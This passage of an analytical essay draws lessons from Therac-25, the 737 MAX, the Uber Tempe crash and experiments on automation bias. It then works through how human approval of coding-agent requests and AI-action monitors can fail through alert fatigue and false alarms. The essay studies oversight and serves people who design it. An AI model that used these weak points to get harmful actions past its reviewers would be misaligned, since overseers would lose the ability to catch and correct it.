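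Regulators noticed some of the problems with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, but acted slowly. In November 1985, Canada's radiation authority asked the manufacturer, AECL, to remove the option of resuming treatment after a dose-rate fault. AECL instead cut the number of retries from five to three. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the machine defective in May 1986, then exchanged plans and questions with AECL for months while hospitals kept using it. The sixth overdose occurred in January 1987. American rules then required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries, even though hospitals often saw them first.

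Leveson and Turner warn against naming a single cause, and they had to infer much about how AECL worked. One programmer had written the software over several years, and the AECL employees questioned in a lawsuit could not describe his education or experience. But their account gives little reason to blame the operators, who had followed normal practice while the machine gave them false readings.

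### Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing also gave software control over something dangerous and relied on pilots to correct any fault. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

Barkett and colleagues trace the design to competition with Airbus. Updating the old 737 was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft, and it spared airlines the cost of simulator training. The update's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, and MCAS was meant to compensate. It began as a minor system for rare situations. Boeing later gave it more power over the aircraft while letting it act on only one of the two available sensors.

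If MCAS malfunctioned, Boeing expected pilots to recognise a known type of emergency and switch off the motor that MCAS was using. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that official guidance assumed a response within four seconds. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Airline pilots had less information than he did, because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals.

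The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing had tested these assumptions about pilots' reactions to the nose-down movement without simulating the sensor failure that caused it. On the real flights, that failure also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the crews had to identify the dangerous fault amid several alarms, as the operators at Three Mile Island had.

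The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same problem in the same aircraft. With help from an extra pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor and landed safely. Their success shows that the emergency was survivable, but Boeing had to design for an ordinary crew of two. The Ethiopian pilots knew about the first crash and switched off the motor, but then could not move the controls by hand at the speed they were flying.

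US law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorise a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf, partly because the manufacturer has more specialists. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX this way. According to Barkett and colleagues, decades of mostly successful cooperation had led the FAA to trust Boeing instead of checking independently. Congressional investigators found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers' concerns. Barkett and colleagues compare this delegation with self-certification by AI companies, although Boeing still needed the FAA's approval before airlines could fly the plane.

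Official inquiries disagreed about the pilots' role. Indonesia's report on the Lion Air crash listed nine contributing factors, including design, maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency. Ethiopia's final report focused on MCAS, and American and French investigators objected that it included too little about the crew. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a Boeing technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. In November 2025, a judge dismissed the case against the company at the government's request.

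### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's procedures required the operator in the driver's seat to watch the road, with her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the impact.

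| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification keeps changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second, with no alert |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
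| 0.2 | An alert sounds as the software starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded its record of her movement, so it could not predict her path. It also had no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second pause to stop the car from braking hard for hazards that weren't there. Even after the pause, the software would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision, not if it could only make the collision less severe.

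The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies said the two systems were incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's path. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

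The alert came far too late to help, so safety depended on the operator watching the road. She probably had time to react. At nearly 45 miles per hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would need about 170 feet to stop on that road, a distance the car covered in 2.6 seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But she was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards it.

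The NTSB calls long distraction of this kind a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people check a system less once they rely on it. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. But boredom can't be the whole explanation, because she had put the phone in place before leaving the garage.

Uber had a camera pointing at the operator but rarely reviewed the footage from such cameras. It had never reprimanded her, and had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The company had also removed the second operator from its test cars, and it had no corporate safety plan. After the crash, it brought back the second operator, installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and made Volvo's emergency braking available alongside its own system. At least some of these safeguards had been feasible before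 the crash, since Uber had once used two operators.

There was little outside oversight. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing, and state bodies told investigators that they had collected no safety information from the companies, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, invited but did not require companies to submit safety self-assessments.

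The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the automated system. The contributing factors it listed were Arizona's weak oversight, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. Visual Expert, a website on human perception and accidents, calls this conclusion surprising given what the NTSB had found about Uber. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, but the criminal case also focused on the operator. A prosecutor decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

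### The "moral crumple zone"

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people often blame the wrong party after an automated system fails. She compares the operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest the machine takes the blame despite having had little control over the machine, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. Three Mile Island is one of her main examples.

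The idea fits some of these four accidents better than others. It describes the first reaction to Three Mile Island better than the commission's eventual findings. It hardly fits the Therac-25, where AECL defended its machine by denying that there had been an overdose. The outcome in Tempe seems to fit well, since the operator has a criminal record and Uber does not. But she had more control than Elish's description suggests, because she could have put the phone away.

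The main objection to shifting all the blame to the organisation is that operators can be at fault too. The operator in Tempe broke a rule she knew, and her job was to pay attention. If companies always took the blame, operators would have less reason to stay alert. Managers and engineers are also individuals, and saying "the system failed" can excuse them as easily as it excuses an operator.

The objection is sound, but it does not clear the company, because blaming one party need not reduce the blame on another. It is fairer to judge each person by what they could know, how long they had and what they could have done. By that standard, the Therac-25 operators deserve almost no blame and the pilots of the 737 MAX very little. The operators at Three Mile Island deserve some, though they acted largely as they had been trained to. The operator in Tempe deserves a good deal, and so do the managers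 who left her alone to watch a mostly reliable machine and seldom checked on her. Bainbridge had explained 35 years earlier why that arrangement fails.

The same test could apply to employees at an AI company who approve an agent's risky actions. If requests arrive faster than anyone can read them, an employee's approval identifies who will be blamed but is not evidence that anyone checked the request.

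### Driver assistance and driverless cars since 2025

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found a driver 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019. The driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it with his foot on the accelerator. The car ran through a junction, killing a young woman and badly injuring her boyfriend. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla blamed the driver and said it would appeal.

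The verdict shows that a jury can hold a distracted driver mainly responsible and still punish the company. It doesn't establish a general rule, since California juries had cleared Tesla in two Autopilot cases in 2023.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the company's "Full Self-Driving" software had run red lights or entered the wrong lane. The software requires a driver to supervise it, and the agency planned to examine what warning drivers got and how long they had to respond.

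A driverless car has no operator on board to blame. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo robotaxi for an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because it had no driver. That December, Waymo recalled its software after some cars passed stopped school buses, and the NTSB opened an investigation the following month. Waymo's cars can still refer a confusing scene to remote staff, so investigators may again have to establish what a person could see and how long they had to answer.

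## Experiments on how people follow procedures and watch machines

After a crash, investigators may be able to show that an operator looked away, but not how many other people in the same situation would have looked away too. An experimenter can show many people the same fault and count how many catch it. Most of the classic experiments were about radar and aircraft. More recently, researchers have also tested people who check the work of AI models.

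### Watching for rare events

In the 1940s, the Royal Air Force asked for research into why radar operators missed signals during a long watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had servicemen watch a pointer that moved round a blank clock face in regular steps but occasionally jumped two steps at once. They had to press a key whenever it jumped. After half an hour, their accuracy had fallen by about 10 percentage points, and it then declined more slowly until the session ended at two hours. Bainbridge's half-hour limit comes from research like this, but she states it rather strongly, since Mackworth's participants still caught roughly three-quarters of the jumps after the first half-hour.

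Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how well people notice faults that automated monitoring misses. Their 24 volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while software monitored the engines. The software sometimes missed a fault, and the volunteers were supposed to notice. When the software's reliability stayed constant, they caught about 33 per cent of the faults it missed. When its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes, they caught 82 per cent.

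In a further experiment, people whose only task was monitoring detected the failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied. Evidently people could spot the failures, but they stopped looking at a system that seemed predictable when they had other work. An engineer who writes code while on call for alerts is in much the same position as the busy volunteers.

People also make errors when a machine advises them. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested both kinds of error on a basic flight simulator. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the experiment used 80 student volunteers and gave half an automated aid. Everyone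 had instruments that were always right, while the aid was right most of the time.

When the aid failed to report an event, students using it missed the event about 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students who had only the instruments. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, although the instruments contradicted it. These figures cover only the cases where the aid failed. An aid that is nearly always right could still reduce the total number of errors, as automation did in the hypothetical plant where operators were out of practice.

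Professional pilots make such errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put airline pilots through simulated flights and told some of them that they would have to account for their performance. This made no significant difference, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing warning signs that had never appeared, which is a reason to check what staff say after an incident against the logs.

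The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that practice alone does not overcome complacency, and that training, instructions and teamwork do not prevent automation bias. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) add that the term "over-reliance" can mislead, because managers who use it tend to respond with more training when the error may have other causes. For example, someone who knows that an alarm catches 95 per cent of faults has good reason to find its silence reassuring, and will miss some faults without being lazy or badly trained.

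### Checking the work of AI models

Effort affects how well people check a machine's output, even when the task is simple. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. People who viewed AI favourably also corrected fewer.

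The effect on specialists can be large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced radiologists fell from 79.7 per cent to 19.8 per cent. The accuracy of the most experienced fell less, from 82.3 per cent to 45.5 per cent, but they were still wrong on more than half of these mammograms. A product wrong this often would probably lose its users' trust within weeks, so the figures may not apply to a real clinic.

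*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, and wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. The review also reports that showing people the AI's reasons does not reliably help and sometimes makes them trust a wrong answer more.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) tested whether a better procedure would help people check a language model's answers. Participants knew the model was usually right but not always. They questioned it about a problem and then chose between two answers. The researchers showed some of them an argument from the model for each answer. These arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In another experiment, participants researched the answers online and became more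 confident in what the system had told them, even when it was wrong. The first experiment used GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model. People may find it harder to catch a current model's errors because they less often know something the model doesn't.

Some studies find no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares four of these with nine that did find it. Many of the nine used online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in tasks such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The other four all gave experts tasks that suited their expertise. Where studies of experts doing realistic work did find a bias, it was much weaker.

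A trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments. The researchers did little better than chance at telling apart the notes of physicians with and without the chatbot's help, so wholesale copying is unlikely. The trial doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors the physicians would have caught, because that would require knowing when the chatbot was wrong.

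### Approving a coding agent's requests

Software developers now make decisions of this kind many times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes an earlier figure of 93 per cent.

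A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 1 request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent. To find out whether people are checking, someone has to include a request they should refuse.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who had to approve or refuse requests. At some point in each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run whatever the tester decided. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may not explain all of that fall, because testers who click quickly could also get through the most requests.

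The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. But they knew someone was evaluating them, although not for what, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of the requests with an automated check, and an agent that interrupts less is easier to sell. Even so, the true figure would have to be several times higher for the approvals to be a dependable safeguard.

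Users are more critical when an agent presents a whole plan, and reject 39 per cent of plans. They may reject many because they want something different, not because the plan is unsafe. But the contrast suggests that people do read requests that are infrequent and contain a real choice. If so, a company's staff might check requests better if they were asked fewer questions.

Many users also switch the safeguard off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. According to Resilient Cyber, users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions at first and in more than 40 per cent as they gain experience. Anthropic's study, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), acknowledges that some of this change may reflect preference rather than growing trust, because the product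 asks for approval by default and people adjust that setting as they get to know the product.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in. This could be a sensible adjustment of the kind Hollnagel describes. It works less well for actions nobody can undo, because the user may notice them too late.

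### When almost every alarm is false

A company can have a monitor examine every action and send only the suspicious ones to a person. Suppose AI agents take 100,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor catches 95 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. On average, the result is:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | 1,999.8 | 2,009.3 |
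| Not flagged | 0.5 | 97,990.2 | 97,990.7 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

The people on call get about 2,000 alerts, and only about 0.5 per cent of them are real. The monitor's error rate is low, but false alarms far outnumber real ones because harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones.

At ten minutes each, the alerts would take one person about 335 hours, or more than eight working weeks, so staff will look for a quicker way to deal with them. They will typically see about 210 false alarms for every real one, and will learn the usual innocent explanations. Someone who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99.5 per cent of the time and would appear very efficient, while stopping a run over a false alarm causes a delay that everyone notices. For similar reasons, the staff at Three Mile Island had learned to work with dozens of alarms lit.

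The monitor's 95 per cent is then a poor guide to how well the whole safeguard works. If reviewers recognised harmful actions only as often as Anthropic's testers did, they would stop 13.6 per cent of the 9.5 that reached them, or about 1.3 of the original 10.

The problem may not show up when the company tests the monitor, because engineers often test detectors on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. In such a test, about 98 per cent of this monitor's alerts would be real. To make even half of the alerts real in use, the engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2 per cent to about 0.01 per cent without catching fewer harmful actions.

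A second automated check is often more practical. If it also forwards 95 per cent of the harmful actions and 2 per cent of the harmless ones, and its errors are unrelated to the monitor's, the staff get about 49 alerts, of which 9 are real. That is few enough to investigate properly, but the system misses about one harmful action in ten instead of one in twenty. The gain would be much smaller if both checks flagged the same innocent behaviour, which is likely if engineers built them from similar models.

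### Near misses and hindsight

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that people tend to treat a near-miss, such as an alert about a real problem that does no damage, as a success when it should be a useful warning. They asked students, and NASA employees and contractors, to rate the manager of a space mission that succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the manager whose mission failed.

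Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do. Participants chose between a riskier and a safer course for a mission. Both groups received the same data on failures, but one group also received a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier course more often.

This could be a reasonable response, because surviving a hazard is some evidence that the hazard is small. Suppose the chance of failure on each attempt is either 10 or 40 per cent, and the two seem equally likely, so the average risk is 25 per cent. After three attempts without a failure, the lower figure is more likely to be right, and the average falls to about 17 per cent. But Dillon and Tinsley found that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability. An engineer may therefore quote the correct risk and still worry about it less than before.

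In a later paper, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger and take more risks, while people who see it as a disaster that almost happened are more inclined to take precautions (abstract quoted by Schneier, 2015, in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*). An incident report could therefore include what would have happened without the lucky circumstance.

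Leaders may also influence whether people recognise near misses. Researchers examined NASA's records of in-flight anomalies on uncrewed missions from 1989 to 2010. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that the agency was more likely to recognise near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the project's importance. This is a correlation, but it comes from real engineers over two decades rather than from a short exercise.

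Once a disaster has happened, people make the opposite error and think that it was easy to foresee. In a 1975 study, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34 per cent on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. He told others that the Gurkhas had won, or that the war had ended in stalemate, and they too raised the probability of the outcome they had heard. The effect remained even when he asked people to answer as if they did not know the result.

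A reviewer could therefore judge the same decision as sound or reckless depending on luck. Reviewers can avoid this by judging decisions before the outcome is known, or by assessing the records without being told what happened. Knowing the outcome could also distort any judgement of how OpenAI's staff handled an alert on 27 June 2026, in the Hugging Face incident.

### The surgical checklist

Hospitals have tested a written procedure with professional staff and lives at stake. The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 items, such as the patient's identity and whether someone has given antibiotics. The team confirms them aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) found that deaths and complications fell sharply after eight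 hospitals introduced the checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) also compared results before and after, across almost the whole province, and found no significant change in deaths or complications.

| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in Ontario |
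| Cases before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Cases after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | Fell from 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | Fell from 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

The odds of death in Ontario were 9 per cent lower after the checklist was introduced, and the data are compatible with anything from a 20 per cent reduction to a 3 per cent increase, so "no significant change" does not mean that the checklist had no effect. If the fall was real, it amounts to about 64 fewer deaths in three months. But the results rule out a halving of deaths like the one that Haynes and colleagues saw.

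One explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without making the checks. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* recounts an editorial in which the safety expert Lucian Leape argued that the checklist had probably failed in Ontario because it was "not actually used". Ontario's hospitals had to publish how often they used the checklist, and after June 2010 they reported a rate of at least 98 per cent. An operating-room nurse typically decided whether the team had completed the list.

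Researchers who watched operations elsewhere have found large gaps between what was recorded and what staff did. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, used video and sound recordings to study 45 operations in a Copenhagen operating room. According to the medical records, staff completed 89 per cent of the items on the hospital's version of the checklist, but the recordings showed that they completed 47 per cent. For the pause just before the first cut, the figures were 95 per cent in the medical records and 47 per cent in the recordings. Staff had eight items to cover in this pause, and half of the pauses lasted about 40 seconds or less.

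The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because the researchers counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time, and a nurse could have checked some items silently. However, the staff had agreed to be recorded, which would tend to improve their behaviour. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) drew on 854 observations at ten hospitals and also found that compliance fell short, although Colorado hospitals had reported that the checklist was standard practice.

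Nobody observed the operations for the Ontario study, so none of this proves what happened there. Results from a Dutch hospital suggest that completing the checklist may matter, since deaths fell only among patients whose teams had completed all of it, as teams did in 39 per cent of operations. But teams are more likely to skip the checklist in an emergency, when patients are already more likely to die, and Urbach and colleagues think this probably accounts for much of the difference.

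*Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) also casts doubt on the size of the original effect. It points out that critics offered many reasons why hospitals might have used the checklist badly, but few considered that the checklist might not work. Before-and-after studies often exaggerate benefits. Halving the deaths would also have required more of them to be preventable than earlier research suggested.

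The data from the original eight hospitals give some support to this doubt. Haynes and colleagues measured how often staff carried out six safety steps. At one hospital, staff completed all six for 94 per cent of patients both before and after adopting the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. Something other than these steps must have caused that fall, perhaps better teamwork, chance, or staff taking more care because they were in a study. Haynes and colleagues found that an observer's presence in the room made no difference to the results, but the teams without an observer also knew about the study.

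Ontario may have had less to gain, because its death rate before the checklist was under half that of the eight hospitals and most of its operations were day cases. Even in the original study, the fall in deaths at the four hospitals in rich countries, from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, was not statistically significant. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found a significant fall in deaths in three-quarters of the studies from developing countries but in none from developed countries. The review rated most of the research as poor quality.

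Supporters of the checklist reply that Ontario introduced it too hastily. According to Health Quality Ontario's *The Challenge of Change*, the surgeon Atul Gawande, who helped develop the checklist, objected that the study covered too few operations, that the cases were not complex enough and that three months was too short. His objection to the number of operations is weak if the aim is to detect a halving of deaths, but reasonable if the aim is to detect a smaller benefit. The Incidental Economist's *When checklists work and when they don’t* defends checklists by contrasting Ontario with Scotland, where deaths had been flat for three years and fell after full implementation. Its author suspects that a government order achieves little unless surgical teams also change how they work.

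Ontario did not require formal team training, but 97 of the 101 hospitals told Urbach and colleagues that they had used an educational programme or some other special measure. So a complete lack of training can't be the explanation, although nobody recorded how good the programmes were. In a randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals (Haugen and colleagues, 2015), complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent with the checklist. This trial is better evidence than either before-and-after study that the checklist can work when hospitals introduce it carefully.

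The low starting risk and an inflated early estimate probably explain much of the difference between the two studies, and box-ticking may explain some of the rest. Supporters can't blame every disappointing result on poor use, because then no result could count against the checklist. They would have to measure use independently of the outcome. Urbach and colleagues want safety measures tested in randomised trials, as treatments are. This is feasible outside hospitals too, since researchers have compared workplaces that regulators chose at random for inspection.

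### From the laboratory to an AI company

Many of these experiments used students or paid strangers, who may care less than an engineer whose own system is at risk. The results on experts conflict. Radiologists and pilots made the same kinds of error as novices, but the 2025 survey found much weaker effects when experts did realistic work. An AI company should expect its staff to do better than Anthropic's testers, but not assume that expertise prevents these errors.

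Volunteers in laboratory studies lose nothing by missing a fault, which may make the results look too pessimistic. But they also lose nothing by raising the alarm, whereas an engineer who stops a training run may delay a launch and have to justify it to a manager. Laboratory studies of attention usually leave that pressure out.

Most laboratory tasks also last only an hour or two, while an engineer may supervise the same system for months. In that time, the engineer could learn where the system tends to fail, or could stop checking it. The checklist studies and the records of Claude Code's users are closer to everyday work, but they measure approvals and outcomes better than attention.

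Experimenters also have to make faults fairly common, or they would wait too long to see one. In real use, harmful actions may be far rarer, and people miss more of what they seldom see. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 by having people search cluttered images for a tool. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 image in 100 did. Experiments with common faults may therefore overstate how well people monitor machines in real use.

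An AI company can measure how its own staff behave instead of relying on these comparisons. It could insert harmless test alerts among the real ones, as airports do when they add images of weapons to luggage scans, and count how many the on-call staff investigate. It could also compare reviews marked as complete with logs of what the reviewer opened and for how long. Someone who expects tests may mistake a real alert for a test, so the company would have to make tests rare enough to avoid that and require staff to treat every alert as real until they learn otherwise.

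## How well risk assessments and forecasts foresaw what happened

A company can insert test alerts only for dangers someone has already thought of. The people who write a safety protocol must also judge which dangers exist and how likely they are, and later events show how good those judgements were.

### Failures of foresight

In the 1970s, the British sociologist Barry Turner studied public inquiries into three disasters to find out how organisations miss a danger that builds up over years. In one of them, at Aberfan in Wales in 1966, a colliery's waste tip slid onto a school and killed 144 people. Residents had complained about the tip beforehand. Turner called such cases "failures of foresight". People had information about the danger, but it was scattered among them, or they misread it or discounted it.

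*Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, describes how he found that disasters develop. People start with accepted beliefs about hazards and take precautions based on them. During an "incubation period", events that contradict the beliefs accumulate, but nobody notices them or understands what they mean. Then something sets off the disaster, and people revise their beliefs afterwards. According to Turner, the incubation period can last so long because a "decoy" problem may draw attention away from a larger one, managers may dismiss complaints from outsiders, and people are reluctant to fear the worst. Powerful groups can also decide which hazards an organisation recognises.

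MIT Sloan Management Review's *Information Failures and Organizational Disasters* describes businesses that missed or ignored warning signs. When Firestone tyres were failing on Ford Explorers, no one had all the information. At Enron, the warning signs seemed consistent with what people already believed about the company. At Barings Bank, people noticed the signs but did not act. A company can deal with scattered reports by assigning someone to collect them, but that won't help if whoever reads them explains them away.

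Turner observed that an inquiry turns a confused problem into a tidy one, and he warned against judging decision-makers too harshly in hindsight. Estimates recorded beforehand are better evidence of foresight because nobody can adjust them to fit the outcome.

### The shuttle estimates

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, compared estimates of the chance that a flight would end with the loss of the shuttle and its crew. Working engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100, and management at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

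The engineers' figure was closer to the record of earlier rockets, which had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. That record included early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 more reasonable for mature rockets, and perhaps a little under 1 in 100 with special care. NASA officials replied that the shuttle carried people, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or ought to be.

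The shuttle flew 135 times before NASA retired it in 2011, and two of those flights ended in disaster. If the true risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of at least two losses would have been about 39 per cent. If it had been 1 in 100,000, the chance would have been about one in a million. NASA made changes after the Challenger accident that presumably reduced the risk, so the early flights may have been more dangerous than the overall record suggests.

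People disagreed just as widely about the main engines. Management again estimated the risk of failure at 1 in 100,000, while the manufacturer's engineers put it at 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. The flight record is weaker evidence here, because neither disaster began in a main engine. But the Marshall engineers reported to the managers, so NASA had the more worrying estimate and discounted it.

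### What a clean record can show

NASA's managers also took comfort from the shuttle's 24 flights without a loss before Challenger's last launch. If every flight carries the same risk p, independently of the others, the chance of 24 safe flights is (1 − p)^24. To find the highest risk still compatible with the record at 95 per cent confidence, we look for the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

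(1 − p)^24 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.12.

The clean record therefore could not rule out a risk of about 12 per cent per flight. The upper limit on the risk after n clean trials is roughly 3/n, so NASA would have needed about 300 clean flights to show that the risk was no higher than 1 in 100, and about 300,000 to support management's figure.

A best guess would differ from this limit. Someone who started by considering every value of p equally likely would have put the chance of losing the next flight at 1 in 26, or about 4 per cent.

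A clean record also depends on what counts as a failure. The US aviation regulator counted a crack in an engine's turbine blade as a failure. According to Feynman, NASA came to count only a complete break, and by that definition no engine had failed. An AI company's record may likewise look clean because the company doesn't count near misses.

The calculation also assumes that every trial tests the same system, but each new AI model differs from the last. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's first model has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and that each new model has twice the risk of the one before. The company has an 88 per cent chance of releasing seven models without a disaster. The eighth model has a 12.8 per cent chance of causing one, about seven times the average for the first seven.

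Experience with one AI model can still help engineers make the next one safer. The shuttle's main engines improved with use. Of the 16 problems that Feynman listed as probably solved, 13 appeared in the first half of the engines' running time. But the engineers were studying and repairing the same engine throughout. A company that replaces its model every few months spends more of its time in the early period, when most unexpected problems appear.

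### The wave at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake off the coast of Japan sent a tsunami about 14 metres high into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The plant had prepared for a tsunami of 5.7 metres under the regulations, according to World Nuclear News' *Fukushima faced 14-metre tsunami*. The water knocked out the power that ran the cooling systems, and three reactors melted down.

The plant's operator, TEPCO, had reasons to doubt the 5.7-metre figure. A timeline in Nuclear Engineering International shows that in 2008 the company received a draft paper on a great tsunami in 869. It made preliminary calculations and referred the question of wave height to a civil engineering society. On 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster, TEPCO told the regulator about studies suggesting that a wave of up to 10 metres might hit the plant.

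The Carnegie Endowment (2012) judged the Fukushima accident preventable, partly because TEPCO and the regulator had paid too little attention to evidence that large tsunamis flooded the region about once in a thousand years. Managers can easily put off preparing for something so rare, because the chance in any one year is only 0.1 per cent and a year's delay will almost certainly do no harm. But over the roughly 40 years that the oldest reactor had been running, the chance adds up to about 4 per cent.

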